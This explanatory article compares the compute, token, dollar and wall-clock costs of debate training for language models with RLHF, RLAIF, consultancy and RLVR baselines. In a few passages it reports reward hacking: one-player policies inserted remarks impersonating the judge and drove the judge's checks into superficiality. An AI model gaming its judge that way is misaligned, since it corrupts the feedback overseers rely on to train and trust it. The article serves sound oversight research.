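# What debate training costs: compute, time and samples compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback

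## What is debate training, and what should its cost be compared with?

Debate training teaches a language model by having copies of it argue in front of a judge and rewarding the copy that wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for tasks where human supervisors can no longer tell good work from bad by looking at it. A flaw may be too subtle for a person to find unaided, but a second model rewarded for finding it can point it out. Checking whether a flaw is real is usually easier than finding it.

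Debate training takes more compute and time per example than ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model, which needs one answer and one score. A debate needs at least two pieces of text, the second of which cannot start until the first ends, and a judge that reads both. How large the difference looks depends on the alternative, since the alternatives also vary a good deal in the compute and time they need.

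### The debate game

In the 2018 version, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge, originally a human, reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss.

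Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the players thought worth contesting, and nothing about beaches or February temperatures. A short transcript might therefore stand in for an enormous tree of possible arguments. For idealised players, the paper supports this idea with a result from complexity theory. With real models and judges, it depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

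Both players can run on the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This method, called self-play, keeps the two sides evenly matched and is also used to train the strongest Go and chess programs.

In debate training, as proposed in 2018, models argue with each other during training, and the finished model can simply state its answer. People often take "AI debate" to mean a different procedure, in which several copies of a model argue over a user's question and the user gets the outcome. Because debate training needs the debates only during training, the deployed model need not use more compute or time per answer than a model trained another way. The 2018 paper gives no figures for the compute, time or samples that the training would require. Its one machine experiment used images of handwritten digits, with players revealing pixels to a weak classifier. The players were not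 trained and chose their moves by tree search.

Work on language models has since used two forms of the game. In one, the experimenter gives two debaters a question and assigns each a different candidate answer to defend. Radhakrishnan (2023) and Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters this way on a reading-comprehension test. In the other form, a proposer writes an answer and a critic argues about its flaws. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this form at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge, and ran a two-turn version (answer, critique) and a three-turn version that adds a rebuttal.

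The form of debate affects what a comparison of compute, time and samples can mean. Assigning sides departs from the original design, which forces nobody to defend a falsehood. With assigned sides, the usual measure of success is how often the judge picks the right answer. With a proposer and a critic, the measure is how good the proposer's answers become. Of these two results, ordinary reinforcement learning produces only better answers, so most of the comparison has to use the proposer-and-critic form.

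### One update, step by step

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are fragments up to about a word long. Most of the compute it uses depends on how many tokens it reads and writes. The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts one prompt plus one completion as an episode. In debate training, an episode is one debate, from question to verdict.

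A policy-gradient method changes the weights so that responses with better-than-expected rewards become more probable and those with worse-than-expected rewards become less probable. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward. A now common shortcut, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward. Suppose four answers to a maths problem score 0.75, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 0.5, so the advantages (reward minus average) are +0.25, −0.25, 0 and 0. The update pushes the policy towards the first answer and away from the second, but not towards or away from the other two, which the developer also paid to generate and score.

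In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), most of the human work comes before this loop. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way to build a reward model, which is to replace a pretrained language model's output layer with a head that returns a single number. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used 33,000 prompts for fitting the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Inside the loop, the reward model scores each sampled answer once, and the algorithm then computes advantages and updates the weights.

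RLAIF replaces human feedback with AI feedback, but the name covers two procedures that use quite different amounts of compute during reinforcement learning. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, call the first one canonical. A large model labels pairs of answers once, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels and then proceeds as in RLHF. They note that even a very large labeller is practical here, because it isn't used during reinforcement learning. Their second procedure, direct RLAIF, is the one that resembles debate, because a language model scores every answer during training.

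Debate training adds a critique stage between sampling and scoring. The proposer writes an answer, the critic reads it and writes a critique, and the judge reads both. Kenton and colleagues sample the judge eight times per debate and reward the proposer and critic with their shares of the votes. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The group average is harder to set up here, because a critique can be compared fairly only with other critiques of the same answer. They therefore pick one turn at random for each training question. The policy generates everything before that turn once, as a fixed prefix, then writes several alternatives for the chosen turn. The debate continues from each alternative to its own verdict. Only the chosen turn contributes to the weight update, so in a two-turn debate about half of each batch trains the proposer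 and half trains the critic. When the proposer's turn is chosen, every candidate answer still needs a critique before it can have a reward, but those critiques don't contribute to the update.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the simplest scoring method, in which a program either compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code.

| | RLHF | Direct RLAIF | Debate, two turns | RLVR |
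|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writes, per episode | an answer | an answer | an answer and a critique | an answer |
| Source of the reward | one pass through a learned reward model | a model judge reads the answer | a model judge reads the answer and the critique | an automatic check |
| Needed beforehand | human comparisons, reward-model training | a judge and its instructions | a judge and rules for both players | known solutions or tests |
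| The update trains | answering | answering | answering and criticising | answering |

### Why the baseline changes the answer

Every method here except RLVR optimises a judgement of quality, which can differ from actual quality. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its reward by exploiting the scorer's errors while its answers stall or get worse. Liu and colleagues explain that a scorer's accuracy on its own test data gives little protection, because optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in that data, where the scorer is least reliable. In Kenton and colleagues' one-player runs, the model began inserting remarks that impersonated the judge. Debate training is meant to protect against reward hacking, and whether it is worth using depends on what the developer would have done otherwise.

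Measured against RLHF, debate looks expensive. Once the reward model exists, scoring an answer costs one reading and no writing. But a good part of the gap has nothing to do with debating. It comes from replacing a cheap scorer with a judge that reasons in text, and a developer could make that replacement with no critic in sight. The reverse is possible too. Irving and colleagues expected a learned predictor of human verdicts to judge most debates, which would give debate a cheap scorer of its own. (If the real alternative is direct preference optimization, which learns straight from stored comparisons with neither a reward model nor fresh sampling, the gap is wider still.)

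Direct RLAIF is the closest one-player baseline for debate, and usually the right one. It already uses a model judge, so comparing debate with it isolates the resources the opponent requires. But some model judges do much more work than others. The judge in Lee and colleagues rates an answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, so the judge hardly writes anything. The judge in the Gemini experiments works through the solution in prose eight times. Readers would learn very little about debate from a comparison that used the second kind of judge for debate and the first for the baseline without saying so.

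Consultancy is similar to debate, but one model argues its case to the judge with no opponent. It needs about the same resources as direct RLAIF, and the two can be hard to tell apart in training because they differ mostly in whether the prompt asks for persuasion. Consultancy is useful as a control, because if it does as well as debate, adding an opponent wasn't worth the extra resources.

RLVR takes the fewest resources to score, but it is the least relevant method to compare with debate on resource use. It applies only where something can check the output objectively, as Liu and colleagues stress, and a developer who already had the answers would just train on them. Experimenters include RLVR as an approximate upper limit on quality, to see how good the policy could have become with a near-perfect reward.

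### The cost identity

One piece of bookkeeping covers all of these methods:

**total cost = steps needed to reach a given quality × episodes per step × (generation + judging + weight update) per episode**

The overhead ratio is this total for debate training divided by the total for a named baseline that reaches the same answer quality. The ratio is meaningful only if both the baseline and the answer quality are stated.

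Some invented figures show how much the ratio can vary. Suppose that writing an answer, writing a critique and updating the weights on one turn each take 1 unit, and that a model judge's verdict takes 2. A debate that trains one turn per episode then takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 units. Direct RLAIF takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, for a ratio of 1.25. RLHF with a reward model that takes 0.1 units needs 2.1 in total, so the ratio for the same debate is about 2.4. If the judge's verdict takes 10 units instead of 2, the ratio against RLAIF falls to 13/12, or about 1.08, because both methods use the judge.

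All of that assumes equal numbers of steps and of episodes per step. Per-step comparisons mislead most when the number of steps differs. If debate needs twice as many steps, every ratio above doubles. There is good reason to expect some increase, because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate (the size of each weight change) to a quarter of its value to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch taught the proposer anything about answering. They report that debate took more steps than the baseline to reach its peak accuracy. The paper does not include the step counts needed to calculate the slowdown. A quarter of the learning rate and half of the batch do not imply an eightfold slowdown, because learning does not scale proportionally with either quantity.

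The opposite error is to assume that any baseline can reach the target with enough training, when one that starts hacking its judge may never do so. In the same experiments, debate's peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher than that of one-player RLAIF. For any accuracy between the two peaks, the overhead ratio has no finite value, because more training would not have brought that baseline to the target. For a lower target, the ratio is finite and probably unfavorable to debate. A single overhead figure for debate training therefore applies to only one quality level, and readers need to know which level that is.

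The identity can also be applied to more than one resource, and a design choice can use little of one and a lot of another. Compute, or the money spent on it, is summed over every token on every machine. Elapsed time includes only the critical path, the chain of steps that must happen one after another. Eight judge samples use eight times the judging compute of one but add little delay if they run in parallel. A fifty-word critique may use little compute and still delay the verdict, since it cannot begin before the answer is complete. Memory has to be counted separately. Kenton and colleagues note that giving the two players separate weights, to stop them interfering with each other's learning, would double the memory footprint.

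The last quantity to compare is the number of episodes, or of human judgements where people supply the verdicts. The baselines had already changed before debate training reached large models. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that labelling by AI was more than ten times cheaper than labelling by people, though their estimate covers only the labels and not the rest of a training run. Irving and colleagues worried from the start about the scarcity of human judgement. They wrote that debate could prove uncompetitive with self-play in simulated environments that need no human input and generate samples much faster. They thought the competition might still be hard even if models replaced most of the human judges.

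## How many tokens does one debate use, judge included?

The most detailed public budget for a debate training run allows about 10,000 tokens for reading, 4,500 for writing and 8,000 for weight updates per debate, at a cost of roughly half a cent. That excludes the judge, which would add less than a tenth to the cost if it only named a winner, but would cost more than the rest of the debate if it reasoned at length and voted eight times.

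### Three prices for a token

Reinforcement learning on a language model involves reading text, writing text and updating the model's weights on text. Tinker, a service that trains open-weight models, charges a separate price per token for each, listed as prefill, sampling and training in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*.

Reading takes the least processor time per token because a model can process a whole prompt in parallel. Writing takes a separate pass through the model for each token, since each token depends on the ones before it. Training also runs in parallel but needs two passes: a forward pass to compute the probability the model gives each token, and a backward pass, with about twice the arithmetic, to compute how each weight should change.

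A debate's total token count is a poor guide to its price, because the rate per token depends on the model and on whether the token is read, written or trained on. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, Tinker charges $0.45 per million tokens read, $1.335 per million written and $1.177 per million trained on. For Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the largest model on the list, the rates are $6, $25 and $32.

### Reading grows faster than writing

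Before every turn except the first, a player has to read what came before. Suppose a debate has T turns of L tokens each, and the system that runs the model stores nothing between turns. The second turn requires L tokens of reading, the third 2L and the last (T − 1)L. Added up:

**tokens reread = L × (1 + 2 + … + (T − 1)) = L × T(T − 1)/2**

In a debate of T turns, each L tokens long, the players write L × T tokens and reread all earlier turns before each new one. They write 2L tokens and reread L in a two-turn debate, write 4L and reread 6L with four turns, and write 8L and reread 28L with eight. On each turn, the player also reads the question and its instructions, which add a fixed number of tokens.

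A working system also logged far more input tokens than output tokens. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) describes a model that learns when to stop a debate among several other models. Generating the debates for its training took 9.78 million input tokens and 1.46 million output tokens, a ratio of nearly seven to one. Those debates are meant to answer questions and have a different format, so the exact ratio won't carry over to debate training.

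Reading a token costs less than writing one, so rereading earlier turns becomes the larger expense only in longer debates. If a written token costs 2.5 times as much as a read one, the two expenses are equal at six turns. Most debate training so far has used fewer turns than that.

A judge that reads the finished transcript once adds only L × T tokens. A judge that comments along the way has a quadratic term of its own. In *Debatrix* (2024), a language model judges long debates speech by speech and rereads its earlier analyses. With N speeches and analyses of y tokens each, the rereading adds y × N(N + 1)/2 input tokens. For eight speeches and analyses a sixth as long as a speech, the judge reads the equivalent of six speeches in addition to the original eight.

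### What caching saves

Much of this rereading is avoidable in principle. As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for every token, which the serving system can store in a key-value cache. *MORTIS* (Ma, Dantanarayana and colleagues, 2026) explains that a later prompt can reuse these results only up to the first token that differs from the earlier prompt. Any identical text after that point must be recomputed, because each stored result depends on everything before it.

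Under ideal conditions, prefix caching removes the quadratic term. A player that keeps its cache between turns needs to read only the opponent's latest message, so the new reading falls to L × (T − 1). That is 3L instead of 6L for four turns, and 7L instead of 28L for eight. The provider may still charge for cached tokens. Tinker usually charges a fifth of its normal reading price for them.

The debate prompts that Kenton and colleagues used are far from ideal for caching, because they put the role instructions before the question and transcript. The proposer's prompt opens with a task to solve, while the critic's opens with a statement that the critic is an honest broker. Because the prompts differ from the first words, the critic cannot reuse the proposer's cache of the question, even though both players run on the same weights. The proposer's rebuttal prompt has a third opening, so the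 proposer can't reuse the cache from its own earlier turn either.

Hidden reasoning also prevents the critic from reusing the proposer's cache. The proposer writes its solution after private reasoning that the critic never sees, so the solution follows different text in the critic's context and the critic must process it again. A judge that is a separate model must do so anyway, because prefix caching cannot reuse a cache that another model wrote, as *KVShareArena* (2026) points out. For the same reason, the policy's own cache goes stale at every weight update.

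Reordering the prompts would help with the first of these obstacles. Ma and colleagues studied four agent programs, in which a model makes a chain of calls with overlapping prompts. Between 51% and 92% of the shared tokens missed the cache because differing text came before them. Their system moves shared material to the front and uses a more careful rule for what to keep in memory. On average, it finished jobs about 1.45 times faster than a standard serving engine. In a debate, reordering would mean putting the question and visible transcript first and the role instructions last.

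Another approach reuses the cache even when the preceding text differs, and corrects approximately for the difference. *KVCOMM* (2025) reports prompt processing about 6.7 times faster on average, with an accuracy loss below 2.5% on school mathematics with four cooperating agents. Debaters don't cooperate, so a closer test is *LatentRemedy* (2026), in which agents must interpret the same passage in conflicting ways. On one argument-analysis task, accuracy was 85.91% when the second agent read the passage itself and 2.27% when it reused the first agent's cache. Four repair methods, including KVCOMM, still lost more than 90% of the original accuracy. *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that reuse methods that work for agents writing answers can change a model judge's decisions. Reusing caches this way in debate training would therefore risk corrupting the reward.

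Exact caching works easily when a model produces several continuations of one prompt, as it routinely does in reinforcement learning. Sampled answers to a question share its prompt, alternative critiques of an answer share that answer, and a judge's repeated votes share the transcript.

### A published budget

The half-cent figure comes from a 2026 project that trained debaters on competition mathematics, as Kenton and colleagues did around the same time. The researchers ran it on Tinker with the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct and published a token estimate with their results.

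The longer debates have six phases. The proposer reasons in private and then states a solution. The critic reasons in private and then writes a critique. The proposer rebuts the critique, and the critic gives a final reply. Each phase can use up to 768 tokens. The estimate assumes that every phase reaches this limit, so the debaters write about 4,500 tokens in total.

To estimate reading, the researchers assumed that each phase begins with about 200 tokens of instructions and, on average, two earlier messages, or roughly 1,750 tokens per phase and 10,000 per debate. If every player read everything, the formula would give 15 messages of rereading over six phases. Hiding each player's private reasoning from the other lowers the true count to about 11, but it also makes caching harder.

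Training processes about 8,000 tokens per debate, more than the players write, because the update runs over each player's whole conversation, including the opponent's messages. That conversation is about 3,500 tokens long for the proposer and 4,200 for the critic.

For this model, Tinker then charged $0.12 per million tokens read, $0.30 per million written and $0.36 per million trained on. The researchers did not publish a figure for a run with no opponent, but we can estimate one from the same assumptions. A proposer alone goes through only the first two phases, private reasoning and the solution. It reads 200 tokens of instructions before reasoning, then the same 200 plus its 768 tokens of reasoning before writing the solution, for a total of about 1,170. It writes 768 tokens in each phase, or about 1,540. The update runs over the written tokens plus the 200 tokens of instructions, about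 1,740 in all.

| | Debate: tokens | Debate: price per 1,000 episodes | Proposer only: tokens | Proposer only: price per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10,000 | $1.20 | 1,170 | $0.14 |
| Writing | 4,500 | $1.35 | 1,540 | $0.46 |
| Training | 8,000 | $2.88 | 1,740 | $0.63 |
| Total | | $5.43 | | $1.23 |

The proposer-only column is a reconstruction that nobody has checked against actual usage. By this estimate, a debate uses about 4.4 times as many tokens per episode as the one-player run, before any judging. The debate has only three times as many phases (six versus two), but the models read more text in later phases and the update also covers the opponent's text.

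Each training step used 64 questions with eight debates on each, or 512 debates. At the table's prices, a step costs $2.78. The researchers rounded their totals down and estimated about $2.50 per step, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. They say they had left out the eight debates per question from their first estimates, which were therefore too low by about a factor of ten. They warn that running four experimental configurations with three repeats each can easily cost $3,000 overnight.

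The dollar amounts are out of date because Tinker retired the model in June 2026. At the current price of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which also uses about 3 billion parameters per token, the same step would cost about $10. The ratio to the proposer-only run barely changes, at 4.3. Tinker's training interface uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so its training price may be a poor guide to the cost of full-parameter runs like the one at Google DeepMind.

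The ratio depends much more on how the debate is structured. A debate that stops after the critique costs $2.91 per thousand episodes by the same arithmetic, or 2.4 times the proposer-only price. Longer private reasoning also narrows the gap. The 768-token cap is very tight for mathematics, and Kenton and colleagues think it artificially weakened the policy. If the reasoning were so long that the visible messages hardly affected the cost, even the six-phase debate would cost only about 2.3 times as much as the proposer alone, since it contains two stretches of reasoning instead of one. Caching matters less than either. Reading makes up 22% of the debate's price, so even if every token read came from the cache at a fifth of the normal rate, the total would fall by only 18%.

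The Qwen project updated both players on every debate, whereas Kenton and colleagues train one turn at a time. Suppose they train the proposer's turn on one question and the critic's turn on another, with four alternatives for each trained turn. The first question needs four answers and four critiques, and the second needs one answer and four critiques. The policy therefore writes 13 messages and learns from eight, four of which are answers. One-player training on the same two questions would produce eight answers and learn from all of them. Per message written, debate gives the policy less than a third as many answers to learn from, though the critiques in this setup are short.

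### Adding the judge

The Qwen project's budget leaves out the judge. All six of its phases are for the debaters, and all its prices are for the debaters' model. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the same Qwen model as the debaters in another.

A copy of Tinker's January 2026 price list, hosted by the third-party site SkillsMP, gives a rough idea of the size of the omission. It has the same three rates as above and lists a different 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, at $0.13 per million tokens read and $0.40 written. At that price, the judge would have cost more per written token than the debaters, despite being smaller. This is because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one token, and Tinker prices such models by the parameters in use.

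Suppose the judge reads the four visible messages and 200 tokens of instructions, about 3,270 tokens, and that one reading serves all its votes. In a proposer-only run it reads about 970. Adding this to the earlier totals gives the following, again as a reconstruction:

| Judge | Debate, per 1,000 episodes | Proposer only, per 1,000 episodes | Ratio | Judge's share of debate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
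| One vote, verdict only | $5.86 | $1.36 | 4.3 | 7% |
| One vote, 500 tokens of reasoning | $6.06 | $1.56 | 3.9 | 10% |
| Eight votes, 500 tokens each | $7.46 | $2.96 | 2.5 | 27% |
| Eight votes, 500 tokens each, judge five times the price | $15.56 | $9.86 | 1.6 | 65% |
| Eight votes, 4,000 tokens each | $18.66 | $14.16 | 1.3 | 71% |

A larger judge, or one that writes more, raises the dollar cost of debate but lowers the ratio of that cost to the cost of one-player training with the same judge. A low overhead ratio can simply mean that the judge is expensive in both runs.

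The last row is close to real practice. In Kenton and colleagues' one-player baseline, the judge's visible responses began at about 3,000 words (roughly 4,000 tokens) each. The judge voted eight times on every answer, so it initially wrote about 24,000 words to assess one maths solution, not counting its hidden reasoning.

An RLHF reward model only has to read the answer, so one of the same size as the judge costs about as much to run as the verdict-only judge in the first row. A thousand RLHF episodes would then cost $1.36, while a thousand debates with a judge that reasons at length cost $18.66, nearly 14 times as much. Most of the increase comes from replacing the reward model with that judge, which multiplies the cost by 10.4. Adding the debate multiplies it by only another 1.3.

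In one-player training, a model judge can add about two-thirds to the GPU-hours. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a judge assesses each round of a search agent's work. Training took 58.5 GPU-hours (11.7 hours on five GPUs, one of them reserved for the judge), compared with 35.2 (8.8 hours on four GPUs) for standard GRPO. The judge, GPT-oss-120B, has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, so a dense model of that size would have needed far more compute.

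*DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to check claims by breaking them into questions, reduced compute by using smaller judges. Training took 240 GPU-hours with a 32-billion-parameter judge and 48 with eight specialised judges of 400 million parameters each, plus a one-off 24 to train those judges. Accuracy fell from 86.3 to 85.8 on the main evaluation and by about a point on each of two outside benchmarks. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a judge that uses little compute, but the small judges did not face a critic trained to persuade them.

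### Against a baseline with the same judge

Debate adds few judge tokens compared with direct RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues sample the judge eight times in both, so the judge's extra work in debate is mainly reading a longer transcript. They limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, or at most about 200 tokens, which is negligible next to the 32,000 tokens that eight long votes can take. The number of tokens the critic generates may not be negligible, because the word limit doesn't cover its private reasoning.

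The best measurements of a critic's token use and cost with capable models come from inference. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured the tokens and dollars needed to label one answer as right or wrong when the judge votes once. The Gemini and Claude pairs worked on visual logic puzzles, and the other pairs worked on programming problems.

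| Debater and judge | Judge alone | Critic and judge | Full debate with rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 25,900 tokens, $0.06 | 43,400 tokens, $0.13 | 89,900 tokens, $0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 25,100 tokens, $0.43 | 57,200 tokens, $0.76 | 107,900 tokens, $1.55 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 21,100 tokens, $0.016 | 30,600 tokens, $0.021 | 60,300 tokens, $0.059 |
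| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 19,900 tokens, $0.009 | 27,600 tokens, $0.012 | 56,300 tokens, $0.033 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 12,500 tokens, $0.001 | 20,700 tokens, $0.002 | 35,600 tokens, $0.003 |

Adding a critic multiplies the tokens by between 1.4 and 2.3, and a full debate multiplies them by between 2.8 and 4.3. These figures overstate the ratio for training in one respect, because Elasky and colleagues reused stored answers and did not count the tokens needed to write them, which both methods would use in training. The figures also exclude weight updates, which debate may need more of. Some counts are rough. For example, the gpt-oss records lack any hidden reasoning that the provider did not return.

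The critic's relative cost depends heavily on the judge voting only once. If the Gemini judge voted eight times at $0.06 a vote, judging alone would cost $0.48, and the critic would raise that to $0.55, an increase of 15%. The same calculation gives increases of about 10% for the Claude pair and 4% for each of the Qwen pairs. Before any training, one critique and one verdict from the Gemini pair cost about 24 times as much as the Qwen project's entire six-phase debate, which cost half a cent.

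The assumption that the judge costs the same in both runs may fail as training goes on. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the judge's visible responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as the policy learned to hack it, and its checks became superficial. In debate, the judge kept working through solutions step by step. The length of its responses there isn't reported, but if they stayed at 3,000 words, debate would cost 1.3 times as much as the baseline at the start of training and about five times as much late in training, at the reconstructed prices. The baseline would be that much cheaper because its judge had largely stopped checking the answers.

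## How much longer does a debate take to run?

A debate with one answer and one critique takes about 1.5 times as long as a one-player episode, assuming typical writing speeds and a quick judge. No published account of debate training appears to give wall-clock times, so the closest measurements come from other kinds of reinforcement learning on language models.

### Turns add up

A critic can't object to an answer that doesn't exist yet. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the critic has to wait for the proposer's private reasoning as well as its solution, and the judge then has to wait for the critique. Extra processors do little about this, because a model writes its tokens one after another. The times add up along the critical path:

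**time for one debate = answer time + critique time + judging time**

This example assumes that the proposer writes 8,000 tokens including its reasoning, the critic writes 4,200, both write 50 tokens a second, and the judge takes 10 seconds. The answer then takes 160 seconds and the critique 84, so the whole debate takes 254 seconds with judging. A one-player episode with the same judge takes 170 seconds, so the debate takes about 1.5 times as long.

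A judge can write a verdict of about 500 tokens in ten seconds. The judge in the Gemini experiments started at roughly 4,000 tokens, which would take 80 seconds at the same speed. Debate would then take 324 seconds, 1.35 times as long as the 240 seconds for the one-player setup. The reward also can't be computed until the slowest of the judge's eight votes is finished. Late in training, the one-player judge's responses were shorter and would take only about 13 seconds. If the judge in debate kept writing at its original length, the ratio would rise to about 1.9.

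Limiting the length of the critique saves almost no time. At 50 tokens a second, a 150-word critique takes about four seconds to write, and the critic spends the other 80 seconds of its turn in this example on private reasoning. An extra turn with its own reasoning adds much more time. A rebuttal that takes as long as the critic's whole turn brings the debate to 338 seconds, twice the one-player time. The six phases of the Qwen project also run one after another. If every phase reached its cap of 768 tokens, at the same speed and with the same 10-second judge, a debate would take about 2.5 times as long as the proposer alone.

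A debate takes less time to run when both debaters write their speeches at the same time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had both debaters write opening speeches without seeing each other's, then write second speeches after reading both openings. The four speeches therefore took two serial steps instead of four. To collect training data, they also sampled alternative speeches for one of the debaters, which brought the total to nine speeches and four transcripts per debate, still in two steps.

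Debaters can write at the same time because each has an assigned answer to defend from the start. A critic has to wait for the proposer to finish. It could solve the problem itself in the meantime, but it would still have to read the answer and write the critique afterwards.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one episode takes, and throughput is the number of episodes that finish per hour. At the assumed speeds, a system that runs one episode at a time completes either 14 debates or 21 one-player episodes an hour. Most of the hardware would sit idle, because a modern processor can write many responses at once.

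Now suppose the hardware generates 100 responses at once, each at 50 tokens a second, and the judge has its own processors. The hardware stays busy because some debates are at the critique stage while others are waiting for an answer. It completes about 1,480 debates an hour, or 2,250 one-player episodes. The ratio is still about 1.5, but now because a debate contains 1.5 times as many written tokens. Simultaneous turns would not improve this figure, since they leave the number of tokens unchanged.

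Throughput is fairly easy to increase. In *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, running more episodes at once raised output from 147 to 410 tokens a second before the processors reached capacity. *ProRL Agent* (2026) reports that throughput on software engineering tasks grew almost linearly with the number of machines.

Latency still matters if training is synchronous, meaning the system finishes a whole batch of episodes before updating the weights. Each step then lasts at least as long as its slowest episode. An extra 84 seconds per step adds about 23 hours to a run of 1,000 steps, however many debates the hardware can run in parallel.

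### Waiting for the slowest debate

Responses vary widely in length, and a few are much longer than the rest. The four invented debates below have the same average times as the worked example, and the last column includes 10 seconds for the judge.

| | Answer | Critique | Whole debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate 1 | 80 s | 180 s | 270 s |
| Debate 2 | 100 s | 60 s | 170 s |
| Debate 3 | 120 s | 50 s | 180 s |
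| Debate 4 | 340 s | 46 s | 396 s |
| Average | 160 s | 84 s | 254 s |

If each debate moves on as soon as it can, the batch finishes after 396 seconds. A one-player batch with the same answers would take 350 seconds, so debate adds 13%. But a simple program might wait for every answer before starting any critique. The batch would then take 340 + 180 + 10 = 530 seconds, 51% more than the one-player batch, because every debate would have to wait for both the slowest answer and the slowest critique, which belong to different debates.

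Larger batches make these waits more common. If 1% of turns are unusually slow, a batch of 64 answers has a 47% chance of containing at least one. Adding 64 critiques raises the chance to 72%.

In *FlexMARL*, Jiang, Sang and colleagues (2026) built a training system for groups of cooperating models. It starts each model's turn as soon as the text that turn depends on is ready, without waiting for other episodes. When they profiled a group of models that assists online merchants, most interactions finished quickly, but the longest took nearly 170 seconds. The longest chain of dependent turns determined how long the batch took. They also note that widely used training frameworks such as OpenRLHF, veRL (the open-source version of HybridFlow) and AReaL were designed for a single model. A team that trains debaters on one of these may have to write the scheduling between turns itself.

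The training method can also add delays. Kenton and colleagues compare several alternatives for one randomly chosen turn. If that turn is the critique, all the alternatives respond to the same answer, so one slow answer delays the whole group. If it is the answer, each critique can start as soon as its own answer is finished, but the group average isn't available until the slowest debate has a verdict.

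### Where the time goes

Generation takes most of the time in ordinary reinforcement learning on language models. *DORA* (2026), citing earlier work, puts its share at 50% to 80% of each training step. *JigsawRL* (2026) reports 71.1% for Qwen3-4B on multi-turn competition mathematics and 56.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If debate made generation take 1.5 times as long and changed nothing else, a step would take about 36% longer for the Qwen model and 28% longer for the Llama model.

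*Seer* (2025) found that nearly half of the generation time can be spent waiting for a few long responses after the rest have finished. *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025) reports that adding processors shortens the weight updates but only marginally reduces this delay.

Judging can more easily overlap with other work. The training system in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) scores each response as soon as it is complete, while others are still being generated. A debate judge could work the same way, so only the verdicts on the last few debates would delay the batch.

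Speculative decoding directly reduces the time that long responses take. A method that needs little compute drafts several tokens ahead and the policy checks them together, which is faster than writing them one at a time. *Seer* uses it because it lets training stay synchronous. In debate, it also speeds up every turn on the critical path.

### Learning while the next debates run

The more common remedy is asynchronous training, in which the system keeps generating new episodes while it updates the weights on finished ones. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, an early paper arguing for this approach, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) put generation and learning on separate processors and trained on responses from the previous version of the policy. Training was about 25% faster than synchronous training for a 2.8-billion-parameter summarization model, 40% faster for an 8-billion-parameter chatbot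 and 68% faster for a small model on school mathematics. Final performance was equal to that of synchronous training in all three cases.

Asynchronous training has since become routine at some developers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports using it for nearly all of that model's reinforcement learning. *MCP-Universe RL* found that running generation and updates at the same time on separate processors was about twice as fast as having them take turns on shared processors.

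These gains may not fully carry over to debate. *Laminar* (2025) points out that a system that lets responses lag the model by only one update still has to wait for the longest ones. Debates take longer than single answers, so avoiding that wait would require a larger lag.

Group averages also cause delays, because the system can't compute an advantage until every member of the group has a reward. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the faster members go stale in the meantime. When DeepSeek's engineers started a new prompt only after a whole group had finished, slow responses kept stalling the system. Starting a full batch at a time instead made the training metrics swing wildly.

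*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) samples one response per prompt instead of a group and compares its reward with the batch average. A 30-billion-parameter model trained stably for 1,450 updates on responses up to eight versions old. In a comparison with matched data and lag, the method came within half a point of a strong group-based one. Debate training would benefit because it would not have to wait for a group of debates to finish. However, a batch average mixes easy and hard questions, and debate would also need separate averages for proposers and critics, because their rewards move in opposite directions.

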